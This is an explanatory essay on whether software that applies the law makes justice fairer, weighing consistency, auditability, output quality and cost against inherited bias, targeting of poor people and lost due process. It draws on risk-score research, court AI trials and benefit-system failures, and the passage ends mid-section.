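# Does automated law make justice fairer? Effects of algorithmic legal decisions on procedural fairness, equity and access to justice

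## What it means for a machine to apply the law, and what fairness means here

In automated law, software applies legal rules to particular people, either on its own or by advising an official. A welfare agency uses it when a program works out someone's benefit. A criminal court uses it when a judge consults a computed estimate of whether a defendant will return for trial, and a civil court uses it when a judge starts from a ruling drafted by AI. Closely related tools give the public legal advice, such as what rights a tenant has and which form to send.

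Governments want this software to do more than save time. Sargeant's Nuffield Foundation review of the UK evidence, *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), quotes the British government's aim of "swifter, fairer, and more accessible justice". Speed is easy to measure, but whether justice becomes fairer depends on what "fairer" means, and a system can make justice fairer in one sense and less fair in another.

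### Three kinds of system

A coded rule is a legal rule written as explicit program instructions, so that the same inputs always give the same result. For example, a hypothetical benefit might pay $600 a month, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400. A claimant who earns $900 is $500 over the threshold, so she loses $250 and gets $350. Anyone with the payslip and the regulation can check the calculation. The difficult part is translating the law into code, because a programmer has to decide whether "income" means last month's pay or a three-month average, and whether money from the claimant's mother counts. Those decisions then apply to every claimant.

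A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or commit another offence. US judges see risk scores when they make bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. One prominent instrument, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine factors. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, the designers appear to have estimated each factor's weight by logistic regression (a standard method for fitting probabilities to past cases) and then rounded the weights to whole numbers. COMPAS, a commercial instrument whose maker publishes little about how it works, seems to be a similar weighted sum. The review found only one tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that rested on more advanced machine learning.

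A risk score can be as arithmetically simple as the benefit formula and just as consistent, but its result means something different. The claimant is owed $350 because the law defines the entitlement by the formula. A 30% chance of missing court reflects how often people with similar records missed court in the past, and this defendant may behave differently.

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can draft, summarise and reason about legal documents. Learned Hand, an "AI clerk" that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, drafts orders and research memos for judges. Two large California courts began trying it in 2026, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. Unlike a coded rule, a language model may word the same ruling differently on two occasions, or even reach the opposite result. It can also hallucinate, or produce plausible but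 false text, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. Sargeant notes that connecting the model to a library of real sources makes this rarer but does not eliminate it. However, a language model can work with a wider range of material, such as a tenant's rambling letter, which no benefit formula or points table can use.

### Deciding and advising

Software decides a case if its output takes effect without an official looking at the case, as when a program stops a benefit overnight. It advises if an official receives the output and has the authority to depart from it (an "override").

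The distinction matters in law. *AI in our Justice System* (2025), by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, explains that UK data protection law defines automated decision-making as a decision "based solely on automated processing". The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would bar judges from reaching an outcome through algorithmic output alone and make any AI output on adjudication or sentencing advisory only. It would also ban risk scores from court processes, even as advice. An Indian judge could, with approval, use a language model to research bail law, but could not consult a score for flight risk.

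An official can have the last word without exercising judgment. Someone with ninety seconds per file will mostly click "accept". People also tend to trust automated output over human judgment, which psychologists call automation bias. In KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), Los Angeles County District Attorney Nathan Hochman warns that a tentative ruling written by Learned Hand could sway judges before they have done their own analysis.

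Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override risk scores, so even an accurate tool may change little. They distinguish how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what judges do once they have it, because answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The tool uses the defendant's age, charges and record. The judge has the same information but also sees the defendant in court, and may learn something from an expression of remorse, or may only be reacting to the defendant's manner or to fatigue.

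### Three kinds of fairness

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. It includes notice, a hearing, reasons, an impartial decider and a way to contest the result. The psychologists E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people want a hearing for reasons beyond improving their odds. The book drew together laboratory experiments and surveys of people who had dealt with courts and police. People who lost still tended to accept the result more readily if they had been able to speak and believed that the authority had listened.

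In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment that isolated the effect. The experimenter set a target for students to work towards. Some students could give their views beforehand, some only after hearing that the target was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

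Lind and Tyler's explanation is that people care about their standing in the community. When a judge listens to them, they learn that the authority takes them seriously as members, and they look for the same assurance in politeness, neutrality and evident good faith. But a courteous hearing before a biased judge can also feel fair, so a litigant's satisfaction doesn't prove that the judge was impartial. Lind and Tyler's subjects were dealing with human authorities, so researchers had to run separate experiments to find out how people perceive a machine's decision.

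Substantive equity is fairness in how outcomes and errors fall on different groups of people. Suppose a court needlessly jails one in ten white defendants who would have come back for trial, and two in ten black defendants who would have. Its decisions are substantively unfair even if every defendant had a lawyer, a full hearing and written reasons. "Equity" also has an older meaning, going back to Aristotle, of correcting a general rule where it fits a particular case badly, which is more clearly called individual justice. Individual justice can conflict with equity between groups, because every exception gives officials a chance to favour some people over others.

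Access to justice is the ability of people, especially those without money, to use the law and obtain a remedy. It often depends on having a lawyer. Some people get legal aid (free or subsidised legal help), but many others go to court as self-represented litigants ("pro se" in the United States) or never go at all. A court can hold fair hearings and treat every group alike but still fail to help a tenant who did not know she had a defence.

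### An invented case

Suppose a county pays emergency grants to tenants who are behind on rent and earn less than $2,500 a month. Each year, 4,000 tenants qualify. Applicants wait eight weeks for an interview, and only 1,000 of the qualifying tenants apply, most with help from a legal aid office on the forms. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 15% of the English speakers and 30% of the Spanish speakers. The county then replaces the interview with a phone form and a coded rule. Decisions take minutes, 3,000 qualifying tenants apply, and the gap between language groups disappears because language is not an input to the rule.

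One of the new applicants is a warehouse worker whose employer cut her hours six weeks ago. She used to earn $3,500 a month and now earns $1,900. The rule uses average income over three months, which for her is $2,700, so she is refused. The notice reads "income exceeds limit". At the old interview, she could have shown her latest payslip and explained. Now she can appeal, but that takes six weeks and her eviction hearing is in two weeks.

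Access to justice has improved a great deal in this county, and so has equity between English and Spanish speakers. Procedural fairness has got worse for everyone the program refuses, and this tenant may lose her home as a result. Equity may also have got worse in a way that nobody is checking. If the people with irregular hours are mostly recent migrants, the averaging rule's mistakes fall mainly on them. The county could repair much of the damage by interviewing every refused applicant before the refusal takes effect, but this would use up staff time that the program had freed.

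### Counting mistakes

Arguments about risk scores are largely about errors. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants awaiting trial, 100 would miss their court date if released. That share, 10%, is the base rate. A score flags 240 of the 1,000 as high risk.

| | Would miss court | Would turn up | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 60 | 180 (false positives) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 720 | 760 |
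| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged by the system among those who would have turned up, which is 180 out of 900, or 20%. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 180 out of 240, or 75%. Both figures count the same 180 people, so a defender of the score can quote the lower one and a critic can quote the higher one.

Overall accuracy is not very informative here. The score classifies 780 people in the table correctly, while a program that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly note that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time.

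Suppose the score is used on another 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 would miss court. If it again correctly flags 60% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, it produces 180 correct flags and 140 wrong ones, so 56% of the flags are right, compared with 25% in the first group. The error rates are the same in both groups, but a flagged defendant in the second group is more likely to miss court. This is why measures of fairness conflict when groups have different base rates.

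Someone also has to choose where "high risk" begins. A lower threshold flags more of the people who would miss court, but also more of those who would attend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative choice, which seems right because no dataset can establish how many needless weeks in jail are justified to prevent one missed hearing.

Researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC, to compare tools without fixing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who turned up. If two people who missed court scored 8 and 4, and three who turned up scored 6, 3 and 2, there are six possible pairs. The person who missed court has the higher score in every pair except the 4 against the 6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

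In a 2021 systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS. If the predicted outcome occurs for one defendant and not for another, these instruments score the first as riskier roughly two times in three. This is clearly better than chance but far from enough to predict reliably what a given defendant will do. AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the outcome occurs for about 10% of the people assigned a 10% risk. Very few validation studies report calibration.

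### What people get without the software

Any of these systems should be compared with the justice people get now, and many people get none. *The Justice Gap* (2022), a report by the Legal Services Corporation, the largest single funder of civil legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. The Corporation repeated the figure in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* and still described the underlying survey as the most recent in *LSC says $2 billion needed* (April 2026). The survey predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether free AI advice has changed anything since.

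It is also a count of problems, including ones that nobody took to a lawyer. The figures on people who did ask for help are more concrete. Organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away 49% of eligible applicants, about 1.8 million people a year, for lack of funding. Of those they help, 29% get full representation and the rest get advice or a brief service. In 2026 a family of four in the contiguous states qualifies only with an income of $41,250 or less. The Corporation estimates that serving every eligible applicant would cost $2.1 billion a year, against $979 million to continue at the current level. It has an interest in presenting a large number in a budget request, but even if the true number were much smaller, many people would still be without a lawyer.

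Those who do reach a court may wait for years. India's courts have roughly 55 million pending cases, according to the German broadcaster DW, and hundreds of thousands of unconvicted people are in jail there while their cases move slowly through the courts. In England and Wales, Sargeant describes significant delays caused by court and tribunal backlogs, as well as a shortage of legal aid capacity.

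### AI in courts in late 2026

Many judges now use AI, though mostly for supporting work rather than the decision itself. More than 60% of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 112 of the 502 randomly selected judges contacted in late 2025 responded, and that fewer than one in four used the tools daily or weekly. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so 60% could be too high for that time, though use has probably risen in the year since. The survey paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), also reports that one in three judges permits AI use in chambers and one in four has no official policy.

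The AI tool Learned Hand is an example of heavier use. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, told KFI AM 640 that court systems in ten states use it, including Michigan's Supreme Court. LAist reports that six judges and their research attorneys at the Los Angeles court use it to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, under a contract worth about $314,000. The court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, but the contract also allows use in live cases and covers criminal motions to suppress evidence. In Riverside County, seven attorneys are trying the tool, but not for tentative rulings. Neither court would say whether litigants know about the tests, and both require disclosure only when AI wrote an entire document.

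Some judges are restricting the use of AI in court. On 30 November 2026, Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI while they argue before the court. A lawyer had answered nearly all of her questions at a hearing by reading from a chatbot on his phone, according to *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). India's rules, which would ban risk scores, were still a draft in late November, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported on how AI is changing the country's courts.

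In the United Kingdom, Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in or next to the justice system by mid-2026, 27 of them live. Of the 45, 28 use language models. Twenty-nine serve judges, officials and other professionals, and the 16 for the public tend to give information or sort enquiries and leave final legal decisions to people. The count leaves out basic rule-based automation, so it is a poor guide to the coded rules that calculate benefits and fines. Judges in England and Wales have had Microsoft's Copilot since April 2025, and that September a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm using it in a reported decision, to summarise the parties' documents. The government also plans to test assistants that analyse case material for Crown Court judges, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants*. Sargeant looked for studies of what happens to people whose cases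 pass through AI-assisted processes in the UK and found none.

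## The case that machine-applied law makes justice fairer

People who think automated law makes justice fairer usually start with the faults of human decisions: officials treat similar people differently, outsiders can rarely find out why, and a decision costs so much that many people never get one. The argument that software can do better has four parts, which come from different authors, few of whom would accept all four. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, has campaigned for online courts for years, for example, but still expects human judges to decide the cases in them.

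### Consistency

Two people who commit the same crime and have the same record should get the same sentence, whichever judge hears the case. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that professionals fall short of this standard far more often than they suspect. They call unwanted variation in judgments that should agree "noise". One judge may be harsher than her colleagues in general, or harsh on burglars and lenient with drunk drivers. She may also decide the same case differently on another day. An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving many judges the same file and comparing their decisions.

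The book distinguishes noise from bias, which is the average error, and combines them in one equation: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months, and three judges would give 12, 24 and 36. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but their errors of −12, 0 and +12 give a mean squared error of 96. A coded rule that gives everyone 30 months is always six months too high, but its mean squared error is only 36. By this measure, the rule is better than the judges, and would be even if it were nine months too high.

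This example also shows what critics dislike about the argument. The rule has lengthened the average sentence by a quarter. The equation counts a year too many in prison the same as a year too few, which most criminal lawyers would reject. A rule that is too harsh on one kind of defendant is too harsh on every such defendant, in every court that uses it. *Data-Driven Decisions in the Courtroom (with Benjamin Alarie)*, an American Enterprise Institute podcast introduced by Torres (2026), also asks whether consistent outcomes would be fairer "or merely more uniform".

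Defenders of consistency reply that the judges' errors don't cancel out for the people concerned. The man who got 36 months isn't helped by another man getting 12. A uniform error is also easier to see than the judges' errors, and easier to fix, because changing the rule's 30 months to 24 once corrects every later sentence. But this assumes that somebody knows the right answer is 24 and has the power to change the rule. *Noise* also proposes several remedies that keep human deciders, such as having a few people judge a case independently and averaging the results.

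Consistency also helps people plan. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model, Judge.AI, applies them. The model can give advisory opinions, so people can ask before they act. Kieffaber thinks textualists, who want judges to stick to the words of a statute, have principles that commit them to welcoming such a system.

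How much judges vary and whether software's errors are smaller are empirical questions. The premise that software is consistent fits coded rules and risk scores best. A language model, like a judge, can give different answers in the same case, so a court would have to run the same file through it many times before calling it consistent.

### Auditability

A man who has been refused bail may suspect that his race mattered. If he asks, the judge may lie or may not know, since people often give confident but wrong explanations of their choices. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that software can make discrimination much easier to prove. They propose experimenting on the program and examining how people built it, rather than reading its code, because in general nobody can tell what a program will do without running it.

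A risk score involves two programs. The "screener" gives each person a score. The "trainer" builds the screener from past cases by searching for whatever best predicts an outcome its designers have chosen. Discrimination can enter through either program.

Suppose, for example, that a city's score flags 40% of black defendants and 25% of white defendants, a gap of 15 percentage points. An auditor with full access might proceed like this:

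1. She reruns every file with the defendant's race changed. No score moves, because race isn't an input. This rules out the crudest kind of discrimination and very little else.
2. She gives every defendant the same neighbourhood code, and the gap falls to 11 points. Neighbourhood was standing in for race to some extent.
3. She checks what the trainer had to predict. It was any new arrest, although the city wanted to know who would miss court. She retrains the score on missed court dates, still with neighbourhood held constant, and the gap falls to 5 points. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so the old score was partly measuring police activity.
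4. The last 5 points come from defendants' records of missed hearings. Some defendants may have missed them because they had no car or couldn't get time off work.

The figures are invented, and if the inputs overlap, changing them in a different order would give the auditor somewhat different shares. But she now knows which choices produced most of the gap, and the city can reverse them. If the records are accurate, Kleinberg and colleagues would attribute the rest of the gap to disadvantages outside the decision process. A rerun cannot settle whether the law should tolerate that part of the gap.

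Nobody can rerun a judge's decision with only the defendant's race changed, as they could with an algorithm. Researchers can send a hundred judges a hypothetical file and vary the defendant's race, but that would reveal a pattern across the group, not explain why a particular judge detained a particular man.

Audits can also lead to unexpected remedies, such as giving a program data on race. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for black pupils, a program can learn that those pupils do better at college than their letters predict, and correct for it, only if it has data on race. Removing that data may seem an obvious safeguard, but it may preserve the teachers' bias.

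The argument is weakest on access, because an auditor needs the training data, the inputs and a working copy of the program, and companies that sell these tools often keep them secret. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this. They want the law to require developers to store every component and make it available for examination, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They therefore claim only that software can be more open to inspection than a judge if developers are forced to disclose it. I would add that someone also has to fund the inspection, since defendants who can't afford a lawyer can't pay a statistician to do it.

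Moving decisions into software shifts the source of bias from the judge to the people who choose the data and the outcome to be predicted. Kleinberg and colleagues call these people the Achilles' heel of every algorithm. They respond that designers make such choices once and leave a record that a regulator can review, whereas a judge makes thousands of choices and records few of her real reasons. They expect large gains if regulators do this well, and cite a simulation in which New York could jail 42% fewer defendants before trial with no increase in crime. The simulation concerns accuracy, which is a separate issue from whether these records make bias easier to prove. Whether real audits lead anyone to repair a biased tool is also a separate empirical question.

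Language models fit this premise less well than risk scores do. A court using Learned Hand could test for bias by rerunning a motion with the litigant's name changed, enough times to average out random variation in the model's output. But the court couldn't retrain the underlying commercial models, so it could detect a bias without identifying its cause.

### Quality of output

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Volokh (2019) argues that if a program reliably writes opinions that experts find sound, courts should in principle accept it as a judge, whether or not it understands law. He compares this to medicine, where he thinks patients should use a computer that diagnoses illness reliably, however it works internally.

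He calls his test the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The organisers give the program and, say, ten average judges the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, then reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. The average judge is the standard because most litigants don't get the best one. A program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match stronger judges.

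Volokh chooses persuasion as the standard because lawyers disagree about what makes a ruling correct. Each panellist can apply her own view of correctness, but she has to accept the result, not just admire the craft. For findings of fact, he proposes that contestants watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. The organisers then count who gets it right.

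Courts would then give the program more authority in stages. It would start by drafting opinions for a judge to edit. Businesses might agree to use it as an arbitrator. If judges found that they almost never needed to change its drafts, it could begin to decide cases, though Volokh thinks this would require amending the US Constitution.

In one design Volokh describes, the program writes the best opinion it can for each possible result, then picks the result whose opinion is likely to be most persuasive. The reasons it gives a losing tenant justify the decision but may have little to do with how the program reached it. Volokh concedes this and replies that human judges also reach conclusions by intuition and find reasons afterwards. He also trusts retired judges to recognize manipulation because they have spent decades listening to advocates.

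This reply is hard to reconcile with the case for auditability, where the main complaint against judges was that they give reasons after the fact. A defender of both premises can answer that a program's stated reasons may be no closer to the real ones than a judge's, but an auditor can at least rerun the program. If so, a losing party can't rely on the written opinion for the real explanation and needs an audit to get it.

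A small test could also miss rare but serious errors. If a program makes a gross error in one case in a hundred, there is a 90% chance that ten test cases will contain none. It takes about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Volokh uses ten cases only as an illustration, and a bigger test would solve much of this problem. But it would not protect against people who look for the error once the program is in use, and Volokh names hacking and exploitable glitches as the main practical worry.

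Other critics reject the standard. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) introduces an article in which Nathalie Smuha bases her ideal of judging on Martha Nussbaum's "poetic justice", in which a good judge needs certain inherently human virtues as well as knowledge of the law. For Volokh, a judge's oath and sense of honour are valuable because they lead to fair results, and a program that produced equally fair results without them would be just as good. A blind test cannot resolve this disagreement because the two sides differ about what the test should measure.

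In 2019 Volokh acknowledged that a program able to write a persuasive legal argument might never exist. In January 2026 the lawyer Ehrlich wrote in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* that generative AI reads the papers in a motion and drafts a tentative ruling quickly and competently. It is still an empirical question whether such drafts match judges' own work in a blind comparison, including in cases where one side has no lawyer and has left out its best point.

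### Cost

Susskind's *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019) starts from what litigants want. According to the summary in Slaw's *The Future of Our Courts* (2020), they want their dispute settled, and would rather never have had it, but they don't want courts, judges or lawyers. If a cheaper process settles the dispute justly, tradition is a poor reason to keep the expensive one.

Susskind's first step involves little automation. In an interview with Kaplan, *Online courts, the future of justice and being bold in 2020*, he describes human judges exchanging written messages with the parties over days or weeks, so that people don't have to take a day off work over a small debt. He would begin with low-value civil disputes. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Review of Online Courts and the Future of Justice (Susskind)*, he is more hesitant about criminal cases, partly because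 a public hearing may serve to denounce the crime. The reviewer adds that people without internet access are disproportionately likely to end up in the criminal courts.

Susskind thinks his critics are wrong to compare online courts with an ideal court, presided over by the country's most senior judge, because most people with a claim get nothing like that. UKAuthority's *Courts IT guru calls for worldwide online initiative* quotes him calling these critics "romantic transcendentalists".

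Benjamin Alarie, a law professor in Toronto, and Samuel Becher published *Superjustice* in summer 2026. The publisher's description, in Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Bookworm* (2026), promises justice as "a universally accessible service, not a luxury for the few". In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From legal scarcity to legal abundance*, Alarie says many objections to his earlier work were really empirical predictions about what computers could never do, and that ChatGPT made them look quaint. He has a point about capability, but capable tools don't guarantee affordable remedies. He is also chief executive of Blue J, which sells legal AI.

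In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain why AI may not lower the cost of legal help. AI makes outputs such as motions and letters cheaper, but clients care about outcomes, such as keeping their home. Success in a lawsuit often depends on being better prepared than the other side. If both sides can produce ten times as many documents, each may have to do so just to keep up. Something similar may have happened when documents went digital. They became easier to search, but there were far more of them, and the exchange of documents still accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on cause is thin. They also expect human judges to become a bottleneck, either taking longer over the extra filings or delegating more of the work.

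Automation could help either side in debt cases. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but it asks whether the defendant wishes to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. A chatbot could explain the word in seconds, if rules against practising law without a licence allow it. A first response would help a lot for someone who would otherwise lose by default, even if both sides later respond to each other with more automation. The same technology also lets debt collectors file more claims, and evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger.

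Simshaw, in *Access to A.I. Justice*, warns that poor people could be stuck with inferior AI help, and Karen Eltis, quoted in the University of Ottawa's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, worries that "poor man's justice" could replace fair procedure. Volokh answers that for many people even a mediocre AI lawyer may be better than none. That is a good answer for a tenant whom legal aid has turned away, but a much weaker one for a tenant who used to get an interview with a caseworker and now gets a form, because the form has replaced something better.

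## The case that machine-applied law deepens injustice

Critics of automated law object that agencies use software to repeat old mistakes, mostly on people who can't contest them. Few deny that the software is cheap or consistent. Critics disagree about the remedy. Some want outright bans, or an approval regime like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, as Engstrom notes in *The Automated State* (2024). Others would keep the software and add new procedures.

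### Inheritance

A risk score built from past cases relies on officials' past decisions, some of which were unfair. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) gives the example of St George's, a London medical school that sorted applicants with a program modelled on its earlier admissions decisions. Staff had been rejecting women and ethnic minority candidates whose credentials were as good as other applicants', and the program did the same.

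Deleting race and sex from the records doesn't fix this, because other facts can stand in for them, as neighbourhood did for race in the invented audit. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. A programmer can't delete everything that correlates with race either, because much of it is also relevant to the decision. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) points out that there is no obvious threshold for how much correlation should cause concern, or for how relevant a fact must be to justify using it anyway.

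Barocas and Selbst's legal argument concerns hiring, which Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act governs. The statute covers two kinds of discrimination. In "disparate treatment", an employer treats someone worse because of race or sex, and the applicant usually has to prove intent. Inherited bias rarely involves any. Barocas and Selbst describe it as a by-product of using the algorithm that no programmer chose, which also makes it hard to trace or to explain to a court. In "disparate impact", a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another. Intent doesn't matter, but the case has three stages:

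1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the employer as well and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Barocas and Selbst expect many applicants to lose at the second stage. Training searches for whatever predicts the chosen outcome, so the employer can nearly always show that the model predicts it. Suppose the outcome is supervisors' ratings, and supervisors marked black employees down. A model trained on those ratings will predict them well, and a check against the same ratings will confirm that it works. At the third stage, the applicant has to propose something better without the employer's data.

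Even the first stage is less mechanical than many developers assume. They often test their tools against the "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) argues that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination and is too crude to identify the practices that deserve scrutiny. An employer that hires 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 75% and fails, though hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. If it hires 6,000 of 10,000 men and 4,900 of 10,000 women, the ratio is about 82% and it passes, although it has hired 1,100 fewer women than men.

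People facing a court or a welfare agency have even weaker legal protection. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), anyone bringing an equal protection claim under the US Constitution has had to prove that the government meant to discriminate. Some statutes also cover unintentional discrimination, known as disparate impact, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give enforcement of those provisions a low priority. A defendant could show that a bail score flags black people twice as often as white people and still have no claim.

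In *Gender Bias in Judicial Algorithms*, a 2025 expert paper for UN Women, Kraft-Buchman applies the argument to women. A score that penalises gaps in employment penalises people who stopped work to look after children. A tool may count a woman's family network as dependency but a man's friends as support. Judges have discounted women's testimony, and software trained on court records could learn to do the same.

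The paper's argument is better than its evidence. For example, it describes HART, the tool used by police in Durham, England, as a Dutch system, and several of its footnotes cite works on other subjects. Its remedies also conflict. Kraft-Buchman wants risk scores to exclude gender and to have equal error rates for men and women. Women tend to reoffend less than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender will tend to overstate women's risk.

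Barocas and Selbst trace this kind of conflict to two theories of discrimination law. Under anticlassification, the law forbids sorting people by race or sex. Under antisubordination, the law exists to end the inferior position of some groups, and officials may have to consider race or sex to do that.

The best reply to the inheritance argument is that engineers can measure inherited bias and remove much of it. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) proposes giving a program data on race during training but not when it scores anyone, and argues that this would comply with Title VII. Suppose caseworkers used to add 10 points to the fraud rating of every black claimant, wherever the claimant lived. Black people make up 80% of claimants in the north of the town and 20% in the south. The ratings are therefore 8 points too high on average in the north and 2 points too high in the south, so a program trained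 without data on race will learn to add 6 points for living in the north. A program trained with that data can attribute all 10 points to race rather than neighbourhood. The agency can then remove the caseworkers' bias by scoring all new claimants as if they were the same race.

The law professor Ignacio Cofone would intervene earlier and alter the training data to prevent a discriminatory result. Both repairs require someone to know which parts of the record are unfair. If police searched black drivers more often, some of the convictions on file exist only because of those extra searches, and no technique can show which. Barocas sees an opportunity here, because people who turn a decision into a formula have to spell out their goals and can then argue about them. An agency that wants to reduce inherited bias usually can, but few people can force it to because the law is weak.

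### Targeting

Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, argues in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that governments try out automation first on poor people, who have to accept scrutiny that others would refuse. She calls the result a "digital poorhouse", after the institutions that once confined people who asked for relief.

In one of her cases, Indiana hired a group of contractors led by IBM in 2006 to replace much of its local casework with online forms and call centres. Over three years, the state refused more than a million applications for benefits, 54% more than in the three years before. Many refusal notices gave the reason as "failure to cooperate", which could mean a missed phone call or an unsigned page, and applicants had to work out which it was.

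In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Eubanks found that a family's score for possible child neglect could rise because the parents had asked the county for help. The county scored reports of neglect using public records, including those of its own mental health and addiction services. Parents who pay for a private therapist or clinic leave no such record.

Kevin De Liban, a former legal aid lawyer, fought an algorithm that cut disabled people's home care in Arkansas. In 2024 he published TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI*, which concludes that AI decides some basic aspect of life for essentially all 92 million Americans with incomes below twice the poverty line. The count includes 73 million people in Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), 42 million who get food aid and 39.8 million whose landlords use background screening. These groups overlap. The report defines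 AI broadly and counts everyone exposed to it, whether or not it harmed them, so a family correctly approved for food aid counts the same as one wrongly accused of fraud.

A less sinister explanation for the pattern is that agencies automate where they have millions of similar files, as benefit programmes do. Tax offices and credit card companies have them too, and they deal with many rich people. Keeping software away from the poor could also leave them waiting. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters drew on more than thirty interviews for *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026). They accept that AI in justice systems brings risks of bias and lost accountability, and they found little hard evidence about its effect on public trust. But they warn that refusing it on principle may also do harm, since billions of people have unmet legal needs.

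However, the number of files doesn't explain how agencies choose to use them. An agency can use the same data to look for fraud or to find people who qualify for help but have never applied. The Trump administration gave the data company Palantir a no-bid contract to search for alleged fraud by people who receive food aid, according to The Nation's *We All Hate AI*. Eubanks's argument would be much weaker if governments put as much effort into finding eligible people as into searching for fraud. It is strongest for people who can't vote against a government that fails to do so, such as the refugees and asylum seekers whom Amnesty International lists among the people most affected by technology and inequality.

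### Loss of process

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) starts from a distinction the US Supreme Court drew in two tax cases. In 1908 the Court held that Denver owed a hearing to landowners charged a special tax, because the tax depended on facts about each owner's property. In 1915 it found no such right when the state raised the valuation of all property in the city, because it would be impractical to hear everyone affected by a general rule.

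Adjudication decides a particular person's case after giving that person notice and a hearing. In rulemaking, which sets rules for many people, the public gets a chance to read the proposal, comment on it and hold politicians responsible. Each procedure makes up for the limits of the other, so someone who has no say in an income limit can still argue that her income is below it.

Citron argues that software combines making rules with deciding individual cases and leaves people without the protections of either. Programmers who translate a statute into code often change its meaning, usually by accident. In the invented county with the rent grants, whoever chose a three-month average made a new rule about who qualifies, and the public could not comment on it. The program then applied that rule to the warehouse worker without a hearing.

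Citron's main real-world example is the Colorado Benefits Management System. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law.

An appeal was unlikely to expose such a mistake because the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, and hearing officers tend to assume that a computer is right. An expert could examine the code and testify, but under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts weigh the benefit of extra procedure against its cost. If the expert would charge $50,000 and the claimant stands to lose $2,400 a year in food aid, paying for the expert looks absurd. But if the same line of code has cut off 1,000 people, together they are losing $2.4 million a year, and a court that considers only the one hearing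 won't count the other claimants' losses.

Automation can also influence which policies officials enact. Citron cites a Massachusetts legal services worker who said that technology specialists there had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be hard to automate.

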